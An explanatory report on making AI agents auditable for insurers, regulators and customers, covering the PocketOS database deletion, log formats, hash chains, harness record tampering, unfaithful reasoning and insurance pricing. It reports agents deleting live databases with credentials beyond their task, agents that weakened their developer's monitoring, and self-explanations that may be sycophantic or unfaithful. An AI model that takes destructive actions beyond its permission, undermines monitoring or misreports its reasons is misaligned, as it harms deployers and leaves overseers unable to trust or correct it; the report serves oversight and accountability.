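# Whether insurers, regulators and users will require AI agents to be auditable

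## AI agents, audits and the three parties that could demand them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans, and acts through tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems with limited human supervision. An agent is auditable if someone other than its operator can establish, from records and tests, what it did, on whose authority and under which controls. Three parties might require this: insurers, who pay for some of the losses that agents cause; regulators, who set the rules for using them; and customers, who buy agents or depend on firms that run them.

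### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it hit a credential that did not match. It looked for another and found an API token, a string of characters that a program uses to prove it is authorized to act, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway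 one command to delete a storage volume. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, and within nine seconds the live data and the backups in the same volume were gone.

The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduced Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data. The lasting loss was therefore a weekend of disrupted business and emergency work.

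Other agents have done similar things. In July 2025, during a freeze on all changes, Replit's agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that another agent removed 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

Crane and Railway agree about the command but disagree about much of the rest. Crane wrote that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway answered in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers can choose tokens for a single workspace or project, and that this one had the widest scope because the set-up process made that the easiest choice. Both may be partly right, because a narrower scope limits where a token works, while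 Crane mainly complained about what a token for managing domains could do. Crane also cited Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps off-site disaster copies, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. By August, Salangsang (2026) was telling security managers in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that the three-month-old copy had been lost too, although Crane had restored the service from it. Salangsang did not mention the recovery.

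### What an insurer, a regulator and a customer would ask

PocketOS was the deployer, the organisation or person that puts an agent to work. Anthropic was the model provider, the company that supplies the underlying AI model. Cursor made the product PocketOS used, which was built on Anthropic's model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring agents written by people from insurers, AI companies and universities, calls firms like Cursor downstream developers. Railway ran the system on which the agent acted and had none of these three roles. Each of the four companies would hold a different part of the evidence. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

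An insurer would first check whether the policy applies. Salangsang notes that cyber insurance typically presupposes an intruder, and there was none here, since the agent used a valid credential. If the policy did apply, the insurer would want to know the cause. The model wrongly treated a deletion as safe, Cursor's guardrails did not stop it, PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The division of responsibility could affect the payout, because Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses that originate in the model provider's system. They add that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell such a loss from one caused by a mistake in the deployer's own configuration. Crane wrote about contacting lawyers but did not mention an insurer.

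A regulator would care more about whether the same thing could happen elsewhere than about who pays for one weekend's losses. Until Railway changed its system, any customer with a similar token stored on a developer's machine ran the same risk. Crane also listed earlier complaints about Cursor, including a bug in a mode meant to restrain the agent, which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged in December 2025. To judge whether these cases share a fault, a regulator would need comparable records from several firms. It would also want to know whether any of those firms had broken a duty.

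The rental companies would ask more practical questions, such as whether the restored data is complete, whether an agent still has access to the live system, and whether PocketOS can prove that it does not. PocketOS was itself a customer of Cursor and Railway, and had relied on what they published about their safeguards.

### Transparency, explainability and auditability

People often use these words interchangeably, and the PocketOS case helps to separate them.

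Transparency means disclosing what an agent is, what it can do, how its makers tested it and when it is acting. PocketOS had a fair amount of it, since Crane knew which model was running and Cursor's documentation described guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. Disclosure failed at Railway, whose page for creating tokens, by Crane's account, did not warn that this token could delete a volume. A warning might have prevented the loss, but it would not have helped anyone reconstruct how it happened.

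Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for a system's output. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had acted, and it generated a text listing the rules it had broken and stating that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. Crane treated this as the agent's testimony. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* was more cautious, noting that such systems produce text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that they can be sycophantic. The text may still be accurate. Crane found the rules it quoted consistent with Cursor's published wording and PocketOS's own project rules, which gives that part some outside support, but there is none for the statement about the guess.

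Auditing an agent first requires a log, an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system, and preferably a trace, the linked log entries of one agent task from instruction through tool calls to result. It does not require knowing the model's reasons. A trace of the PocketOS task would show the original instruction, the search through files, the opening of the file that held the token, the command and Railway's reply. An investigator could then compare the end of the trace with Railway's own log. Railway's log alone would not be enough, because its system handled the request exactly as it would have handled one from a person or an automated script, and the token identified an account without showing whether a person had approved the deletion.

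A model may leave a complete trace even if nobody can explain its reasoning. Long test reports published by a company don't guarantee that anyone can later reconstruct what its agent did.

Records were arguably unnecessary at PocketOS, where a spare copy brought the data back. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) then announced a change that protects later customers, making deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its dashboard. An insurer that could make only one demand might reasonably choose the undo button over the log. But the sender can seldom take back a payment or an email, and an undo button does not settle who should pay for the weekend's losses.

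### Four levels of requirement

"Auditable" can mean anything from a file on the deployer's own server to an inspection by outsiders. The table describes four levels and what each would have involved at PocketOS.

| Level | What the deployer must do | What it would have involved at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Log the agent's actions | Software writes down each instruction, file access and command |
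| Preserve them | Hold the records intact for a set time | The log sits outside the volume that the agent could delete, and survives until any dispute ends |
| Open them | Let an outsider read the records | An insurer's investigator, a regulator or a rental company examines the trace |
| Outside testing | Have an outsider test the system | A tester gives the agent a staging task with a faulty credential, leaves a powerful token within reach and watches what it does |

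Keeping, preserving and opening records build on one another. Outside testing doesn't depend on past records, so a tester can examine an agent before it has any history or has caused any loss. A firm that keeps logs for its own engineers meets the lowest level, but its agent is not auditable in the sense defined above, since nobody else can establish anything from those logs. The higher levels are also more demanding for the deployer, because opening a trace may expose customers' data or trade secrets, and an outside test takes time and money and can go out of date when the model changes.

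### Four forms a requirement can take

A legal duty comes from a statute or a regulator, and the deployer must meet it whether or not it wants insurance. A condition of coverage is something the policyholder must do or have before the insurer will issue the policy or pay a claim. A deployer can avoid it by going uninsured, if the law and its customers allow that. With a price difference, the insurer accepts firms with and without good records but charges the latter more. For example, Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted recommended safety practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for malpractice insurance. Lastly, a buyer can write an enforceable right to audit into a contract, or can prefer suppliers who offer one, in which case a supplier that doesn't risks only losing the sale.

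This scale does not include questions or recommendations. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask about tools for observing agents, access control settings and logs of past incidents, but this advice to insurers is not binding. An insurer that asks whether a firm logs its agents' actions, but offers the same policy at the same price either way, has not required logging. Salangsang writes that policy renewals are becoming audits of how firms govern AI, but gives no example of an insurer refusing cover because a firm had no log.

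### How liability insurance works

In liability insurance, a firm pays an insurer a premium, usually each year, and the insurer agrees to pay claims that others bring against the firm, typically including the cost of defending them, up to a limit. A rental company's lawsuit against PocketOS would be such a claim. PocketOS's own outage and repair work would come under first-party insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what terms. An exclusion is a term that removes a type of loss from cover, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI. If a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay for losses it never priced. Insurers call this silent coverage, and Trout and colleagues put it at over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Under affirmative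 coverage, the policy names AI losses and the insurer prices them.

Insurers have trouble with risks they cannot inspect. Adverse selection occurs when an underwriter cannot tell careful deployers from careless ones and charges both the same premium, so the careful ones find it too expensive and leave while the careless ones stay. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, for instance by leaving that token in the file. Accumulation risk is the possibility that one cause, such as a faulty model update, produces losses for many policyholders at once. It is a serious worry with agents because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80 per cent of the business market for access to such models. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims from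 one AI provider's error.

Records help most with adverse selection and moral hazard, because they let an insurer see which customers take care and which have stopped. They do little about accumulation risk except reveal the common cause afterwards. However, in a soft market, when insurers compete for business by cutting prices and relaxing conditions, an underwriter who insists on records may lose the customer to one who does not.

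### The question

Which party will require which level of auditability, for which agents, and by when?

The kind of agent matters because the risks differ greatly. Trout and colleagues contrast an agent that executes trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Even if the two shared a model and safeguards, a rule requiring the trading agent to be auditable would be weak evidence that anyone will soon require the same of the summariser.

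A duty in force in December 2026 is stronger evidence than one that a legislature has scheduled, and both are stronger than a forecast. Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer affirmative coverage of agents, with limits in the billions of dollars, by 2030 if they cooperate on standards, testing and shared data. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which issues a certification standard for agents and so has an interest in that outcome. Insurers could instead exclude agents altogether. That would count against the forecast that they will require auditability, because an insurer that covers no losses from agents has little reason to ask how their logs are kept.

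## What a record of an agent's actions contains and what it can prove

Someone investigating an agent's mistake usually has to work from what software recorded at the time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented example in which a firm runs an agent that can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent emails a document outside the firm. The agent sends one such email on 4 March 2026 and another, to a press address, on 6 March.

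### One email, entry by entry

A complete trace of the 4 March task would start with the instruction exactly as the agent received it. Zhao prints only the entry for the sending itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that stores eight kinds of information about each action, including several of the other entries in a complete trace.

The record also contains the agent's identity and its authority. In Zhao's log, the agent is version 2.4.1 of a document agent, acting for a user called Alvarez. Its authority is a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server, and the log includes a grant number that an auditor can look up there. If one agent hands work to another, the record should also show who delegated the task and how much authority went with it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out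 that without this information, an auditor may see which agent made the final call but not which one started the task.

A record needs two fields for the model version, one for the model that the software requested and one for the model that responded. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names for the data software reports about its own operation, separates the two in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A request for "gpt-4", for example, may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". If the provider changes the version behind the name, the agent may behave differently even though the deployer has changed nothing.

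The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before any task. An investigator needs it to establish which rules the agent was given. The entry for retrieved data lists the documents the agent opened, preferably with a hash of each (a short fingerprint computed from the file's content). The entry matters most when an attacker has hidden an instruction in a document, because without the list nobody can connect that instruction to what the agent did next.

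The tool call is the action itself, here a command to send an email, and its arguments are the recipient and the hash of the attachment. Nian and colleagues describe a log that lists a database call but omits the query. Such a log covers the action, but nobody can use it to reconstruct what happened. They also prove that leaving out one required field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log contains. Tool calls may also help insurers set prices. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) combined them with information about each customer to estimate losses, and cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. They used a simulated portfolio because there was no body of real claims to test against.

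The two emails differ in their human approval. For one email, the authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 on 4 March that Alvarez had approved its recipient and attachment. The agent logged sending it three seconds later, and the firm's mail gateway delivered it one second after that, with a matching hash. For the press email, the server has no grant, and the agent's log contains only a confirmation in its own chat interface, under Alvarez's account. If the server's log is complete, the press email broke the policy, although someone reading only the agent's log might think that Alvarez had approved it.

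The last entry is the result, meaning the reply or error and, ideally, what changed in the outside world. In this case, the result is the gateway's delivery record.

### The formats in use

OpenTelemetry's conventions require only two fields for every agent operation: the type of operation and the model provider. Software adds the agent's identifier and version where they apply or are available. The system prompt and messages are opt-in, partly because they are likely to contain personal data, so a firm can follow the conventions and still have no record of what anyone told the agent to do. For live systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends storing the text elsewhere under separate access controls and putting a reference in the trace.

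These conventions are not final. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in all AI systems. The draft put to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines auditability as the ability to collect the necessary evidence about a system and make it available for an audit. A log entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity rating. The draft has a clause on third-party access, but it lets organisations choose which events to log according to risk. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft, and Zhao found it still at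 that stage in September. A companion European draft, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support the EU AI Act's logging duty, which takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

A third draft, from the internet standards body IETF, covers agents' identities and permissions. Zhao notes that its minimum audit fields include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. An auditor with only those fields could not tell that one of the firm's emails went to the press. AIUC-1, the certification standard of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also requires logging.

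### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

A firm that keeps its own log can usually edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by computing each entry's fingerprint from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, uses the standard hash function SHA-256 for this and numbers the entries so that missing ones can be noticed.

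Suppose an agent makes three payments, and a toy rule replaces SHA-256. The rule multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the amount paid and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. Someone then changes the second payment in the record from 250 to 25.

| Entry | Original amount | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 040 | 040 |
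| 2 | 250 | 490 | 265 |
| 3 | 15 | 205 | 230 |

A checker who repeats the calculation gets 265 for the second entry, where the log has 490. If the forger overwrites 490 with 265, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the calculation now gives 230 and the log has 205. The forger can overwrite that too, and the whole log is consistent again. Only someone who had kept the number 205 out of the forger's reach would notice. (A forger could also beat the toy rule by writing 1,250 instead of 250, which gives the same last three digits. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

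An anchor is a copy of the latest fingerprint, kept elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone detected every edit except the one to the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. The full system, which groups events into batches and publishes a fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain, detected all ten. It also detected forks, where an operator shows different histories to different people.

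A timestamping service that both sides have agreed to trust can provide the anchor instead of a blockchain. But an append-only log that the operator runs still requires outsiders to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes.

A firm can delete personal data and still keep its records tamper-evident. In the aiAuthZ design, the chain covers fingerprints of the sensitive text, not the text itself, so the operator can make the text unreadable without invalidating the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events.

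### Actions that never reached the log

A hash chain protects log entries only after the software has written them. That software is usually the harness, the code that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness writes something false. They added a hash chain to the harness of a coding agent called aider, then made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

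Records can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects a reply if the model makes several tool calls at once, and then records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one model. Across five harnesses, only 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

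Comparing a record with a second log, kept outside the harness, reveals alterations much more reliably than reading the record carefully. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models to spot the altered copies. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the clean originals. The human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37 and 10 per cent. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparison with the second log found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

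Zhao proves that an agent's log alone can't confirm that a person approved every email the agent sent. Suppose the log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log would be the same in both cases, so no test of it can tell them apart. Refuting the claim is easier, because one unapproved email is enough.

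Even a second log may leave the question open. In another variant of Zhao's example, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth. Zhao would have the auditor report this as undecidable and name the missing record that would have settled it.

An insurer or regulator that asks for "tamper-proof logs" could therefore get a log that is intact but incomplete. It would do better to ask for a second record from a component that neither the agent nor the team running it controls, such as a mail gateway or payment processor. In the PocketOS case, Railway's log was such a record. Agent software rarely provides one. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that 13 kept nothing an outsider could check without trusting the software, while the other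 three kept an append-only log that the software wrote itself. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them, which is another reason to keep records where an agent cannot reach them.

Ordinary logs are still useful. When Dai and colleagues gave three AI models the harness's record, the models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent or less when they saw only the final code. That is probably enough for an engineer who wants to fix a bug, or for an insurer with no reason to doubt its customer, but the second record matters once there is a dispute.

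### Why the model acted as it did

The three logs in Zhao's example establish what the agent sent, when, to whom and with what permission. They don't explain why the model sent the press email without a grant, or what Alvarez understood when confirming it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a deployer could log that text as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

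A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drove its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and, where a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

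Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without hints. They asked whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the question in reverse, and looked for models that argued plausibly for the same answer, yes or no, both times. This kind of unfaithfulness appeared in 13 per cent of cases with GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on the test with hints but very well on this one, which suggests that there is no single rate of faithfulness. All these models are old by now.

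In 2026, Dai and colleagues asked three newer models to quote the passages their answers were based on and to mark which passages had support beyond the agent's own words. The models overstated the supported share by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. Between 4 and 15 per cent of their quotations did not appear in the material.

An investigator can still use written reasoning as a lead. If it mentions a file, for instance, the investigator can check the trace to see whether the agent opened it. But requiring agents to explain themselves would be much weaker than requiring them to leave records, because nobody can check most of the explanation.

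### Replaying the task

An investigator who runs the task again to find the cause may get a different result, partly because models normally choose each word with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. OpenTelemetry has a field for the seed, the number that starts the random choices, but by OpenTelemetry's description, reusing the seed only makes the same result more likely.

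Turning off a model's randomness doesn't guarantee identical answers either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) reports that one prompt, sent to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the computer rounds its arithmetic. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and then everything after it. Rewriting parts of the software removed the variation, so a provider could offer exact repetition if customers wanted it enough to accept slower answers.

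The agent's surroundings may also have changed by the time an investigator reruns it. The folder may hold new documents, the provider may have withdrawn the model, and an agent with live tools would send the email again. If the trace includes the tools' original replies, the investigator can feed those to the agent and avoid some of these problems. The investigator can then run the agent repeatedly to estimate how often it makes the same mistake. That estimate may be more useful to an insurer than an exact copy of one failure, but it doesn't prove what caused the original.

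### What outside auditors can examine

Records of an agent's past actions are only one kind of evidence. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares auditors who can only query a system with auditors who can also inspect the model or the documents from its development. For agents, it makes sense to add the configuration and the run records. Zhao separates these two because a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a run record shows what it did.

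| What the auditor can use | What the auditor may find | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the running system | Failures that the chosen tasks happen to trigger | Rare failures, and the causes of those found |
| Configuration: tools, permissions, approval steps | Excessive powers, such as a token that can delete a database | Whether the agent ever used them |
| Run records: traces and independent logs | What the agent did, when and with what permission | Unlogged actions and the model's reasons |
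| The model's weights and internal activity | Weaknesses that appear only under stronger attacks or after further training | How the model will behave with a particular deployer's tools and data |
| Development documents: training methods, data, internal tests | Problems the developer already knew about, and where to test next | Whether the documents are complete |

No single company can give an auditor access to all of these. PocketOS could have shown an auditor its configuration and some run records, but only Anthropic could have given access to the model. An insurer that wants the model inspected would have to ask the model's provider, or rely on someone who already has.

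Checking configurations is the second-cheapest of these options, after queries, but automated checks are still poor. Zhao tested whether a set of rules drawn from security guidance could identify agents with more privileges than their task needed, using 1,187 agent configurations. The rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration.

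### Agent identifiers

If the agent had used its own identity at the mail gateway, the auditor would have known who sent the fourth email. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed such identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents*, which would let the other party know that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. They also proposed real-time monitoring and activity logs, and warned that collecting all this information could threaten privacy and concentrate power among those who hold it.

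Parts of this now exist. OpenTelemetry has a field for an agent's identifier, but the software fills it in and nothing prevents it from entering the wrong one. The IETF draft goes further by putting the agent's permission in a token that the recipient can verify by checking its signature or asking the server that issued it. Under the draft, a confirmation in the agent's interface is not by itself an authorization, which was the central issue with the press email. The aiAuthZ design keeps keys and rules off the machine where the agent runs, so that the agent cannot grant itself permission.

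These are drafts and prototypes. Identifiers help outsiders only if mail gateways, banks and cloud companies check them, and in April 2026 the cloud company Railway required only a valid token.

### What it costs

Recording an agent's actions takes little computing time or storage. In tests on mostly synthetic tasks, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder added about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per action, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log, so 100,000 actions take up about 51 megabytes. Publishing a fingerprint after every 100 of those actions would cost $2.30 in total on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the prices they assumed. Nian and colleagues measured a delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record.

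Full traces cost more to store, because prompts and retrieved documents can be far larger than 512 bytes. According to the ISO/IEC draft, logging also adds complexity and can slow a system down.

The cost of the engineering work is harder to estimate. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype is only about 1,500 lines of code, but a deployer would also have to route every important action through the recorder, look after the encryption keys and store the contents for as long as a dispute might last. If the contents are lost, the published fingerprint proves only that a record once existed. Keeping a second record may also require another company's cooperation. None of the measurements include this work, which would probably cost a firm as small as PocketOS far more than the storage.

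## Why insurers charge more, or refuse, when records are missing

Whether records are worth their cost to a deployer depends partly on how much they save it on insurance. A two-firm example of adverse selection shows how large that saving can be and when it disappears.

### Two firms at one price

Suppose two firms that deploy AI agents are each worth $2 million, and a serious mistake by an agent would cost either firm $1 million. The careful firm has a 2 per cent chance of such a loss in a year, and the careless firm has a 10 per cent chance. Their expected annual losses (the chance multiplied by the cost) are therefore $20,000 and $100,000. An insurer that cannot tell the firms apart would charge each the average, $60,000, before adding its own costs and profit.

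The careful firm would pay more than its expected loss to be rid of the risk, but not three times as much. Economists often model dislike of risk by valuing wealth at its logarithm, so that each dollar matters more to a firm that has fewer. On that assumption, going uninsured is as good for the careful firm as having 2,000,000^0.98 × 1,000,000^0.02 dollars for certain, or about $1,972,500. It will therefore pay up to about $27,500 for full cover, and it leaves when the price is $60,000. The careless firm stays, because it will pay up to about $134,000. The insurer now collects $60,000 against an expected loss of $100,000, so it has to raise its price to $100,000.

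With nineteen careful firms for every careless one, the average price would be only $24,000 and all of them might buy. But Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) proved in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* that even this pool cannot last if customers know their own risk, insurers don't, and insurers compete freely. A rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower price. Careful firms accept because they are unlikely to need the missing cover, which leaves the first insurer with only the careless ones. If the market reaches a stable outcome at all, high-risk customers buy full cover and low-risk customers get partial cover. In the two-firm example, the careful firm could insure only about 23 per cent of its loss at its own low rate, because a larger share would attract the careless firm as well. An insurer can therefore sort its customers without asking for logs, by limiting the cover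 on its cheaper policies.

### When a firm pays to prove itself

With verifiable records, the careful firm could buy full cover for $20,000. It will spend at most $27,500 in total, so the records are worth up to $7,500 a year to it. That is far less than the $40,000 gap between the average price and its own, because the firm can go without insurance. If a customer's contract requires it to hold cover, the records are worth up to $40,000, or up to $80,000 if the insurer charges every firm without records $100,000.

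An insurer has good reason to charge more for missing records once careful firms have shown theirs. Suppose three firms must all buy insurance, their expected losses are $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000, and keeping records costs nothing. Without records, the insurer charges each firm the average, $60,000, so the best firm shows its records and pays $20,000. The average for the other two rises to $80,000, so the middle firm shows its records too. The insurer concludes that the remaining firm is the worst and charges it $100,000, as much as if it had shown bad records, even though nobody required it to have any.

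Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate 1981 papers. Milgrom returned to it in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), which is about sellers who try to influence buyers by giving them verifiable information.

The insurer may also refuse to insure the last firm. The careless firm in the first example would pay at most $134,000. If the insurer suspects that a firm without records is even worse than it looks, and wants more than $134,000 because of that doubt, the two can't agree on a price.

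### Why firms may stay silent

In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed evidence from health care, education and finance and found that unravelling often does not happen in practice.

Cost is one reason firms don't show their records. If records cost each of the three firms $25,000, the best firm still gains by showing them, because it saves $40,000 on its premium. The middle firm would then save only $20,000, so it stays silent and pays the same $80,000 premium as the worst. *Coarse Grades* argues for certificates that show only a pass or a fail, because mediocre firms are more willing to pay for those. Suppose a $25,000 certificate covers the best and middle firms alike. The insurer charges each of them $40,000, so each spends $65,000 in total, which is less than the $100,000 the insurer now charges a firm without a certificate. More firms take part, but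 the best one pays $20,000 more than it would by showing its exact records.

Records also have to be hard to fake. If a careless firm can produce an equally clean log, the insurer can't tell it from a careful one and goes back to charging both an average price. This is a serious problem for agents, because most agent frameworks keep no records that an outsider can check without trusting the software. Questionnaires are no better, because applicants often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, according to Trout and colleagues. Li, an actuary, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents' thin audit trail and unpredictable behaviour together define the underwriting problem. In one of Li's examples, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and it was not straightforward to establish exactly what the agent had done and why.

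Many firms can do without a special policy, and some may already be covered by policies that don't mention AI, so they have little reason to prove anything to an insurer. The theory also assumes that insurers notice which firms provide no records. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. An underwriter who already believes that customers are careful won't charge more when records are missing.

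Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a US car insurer that offered drivers discounts for letting it monitor their driving. The data covered more than one million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. The programme helped the insurer by attracting safer drivers, and those who joined made 30 per cent fewer claims while monitored than afterwards. But many drivers were reluctant to join even with large discounts, and the market for unmonitored drivers did not unravel. Customers who withheld their data therefore faced little of the pressure the theory predicts.

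A mixed pool may also be more stable than Rothschild and Stiglitz thought. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later developed a version of the model in which customers and insurers choose what to disclose, and an equilibrium always exists. With two types of customer, everyone buys the same pooled policy, and high-risk customers also buy a second policy that they don't disclose.

### Why past claims predict little

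Insurers normally estimate risk from years of claims, but agents change too fast for that. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or eightfold over a one-year policy. Customers also change their models, tools and safeguards between renewals.

Old claims can lead insurers to overestimate how often AI incidents happen and underestimate how serious they can be. By one index that Trout and colleagues describe, incidents grew by about 100 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the two years. An insurer that set its 2025 prices by the 2023 rate would have overestimated the frequency about fivefold. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period. Meanwhile, the worst cases became more serious,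 from an airline chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

Tests could fill part of the gap left by missing records. In a performance evaluation, a tester gives the agent realistic tasks and counts its failures. In red teaming, the tester tries to make it fail as badly as possible. In chaos testing, the tester feeds faults, such as false data, into a system of several agents to see whether the faults spread. All three can be run on the current system without records of its past behavior.

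Tests are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an agent that performs 40,000 tasks a year would make about 120 serious errors. The careful firm's 2 per cent annual risk, spread over 40,000 tasks, is one failure in two million tasks, and a tester would need about six million tasks without a failure to confirm it. Red teaming can show that a catastrophic failure is possible but not how often it will occur in ordinary use.

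### The pricing formula

Trout and colleagues propose this outline for a premium:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

For the careful firm, severity is $1 million, probability is one in two million per task, and exposure is 40,000 tasks, so the expected loss is $20,000. Suppose the system and sector factors are both 1, the insurer adds 10 per cent for accumulation risk, and its profit margin is 10 per cent. The premium is then about $24,400, and the most the firm would spend on records falls from $7,500 to about $3,100. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's own costs, such as audits, which would reduce that maximum further.

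| Term | Evidence the insurer could use | Does it need logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: the cost of an incident | Past incidents, similar losses without AI, red teaming | Partly, since logs help explain past incidents |
| Probability: failures per unit of use | Performance evaluations now, claims statistics later | Not at first |
| Exposure: how much the firm uses the agent | Number of calls to the model, or amount of text processed | Yes, but totals are enough |
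| System: design and safeguards | Permissions, filters, human oversight | Partly, to show that the safeguards operate |
| Sector: the business the agent works in | The firm's application | No |
| Accumulation loading: losses shared with other customers | The models, cloud companies and tools the firm depends on | No, a list of suppliers is enough |
| Profit margin | The insurer's own decision | No |

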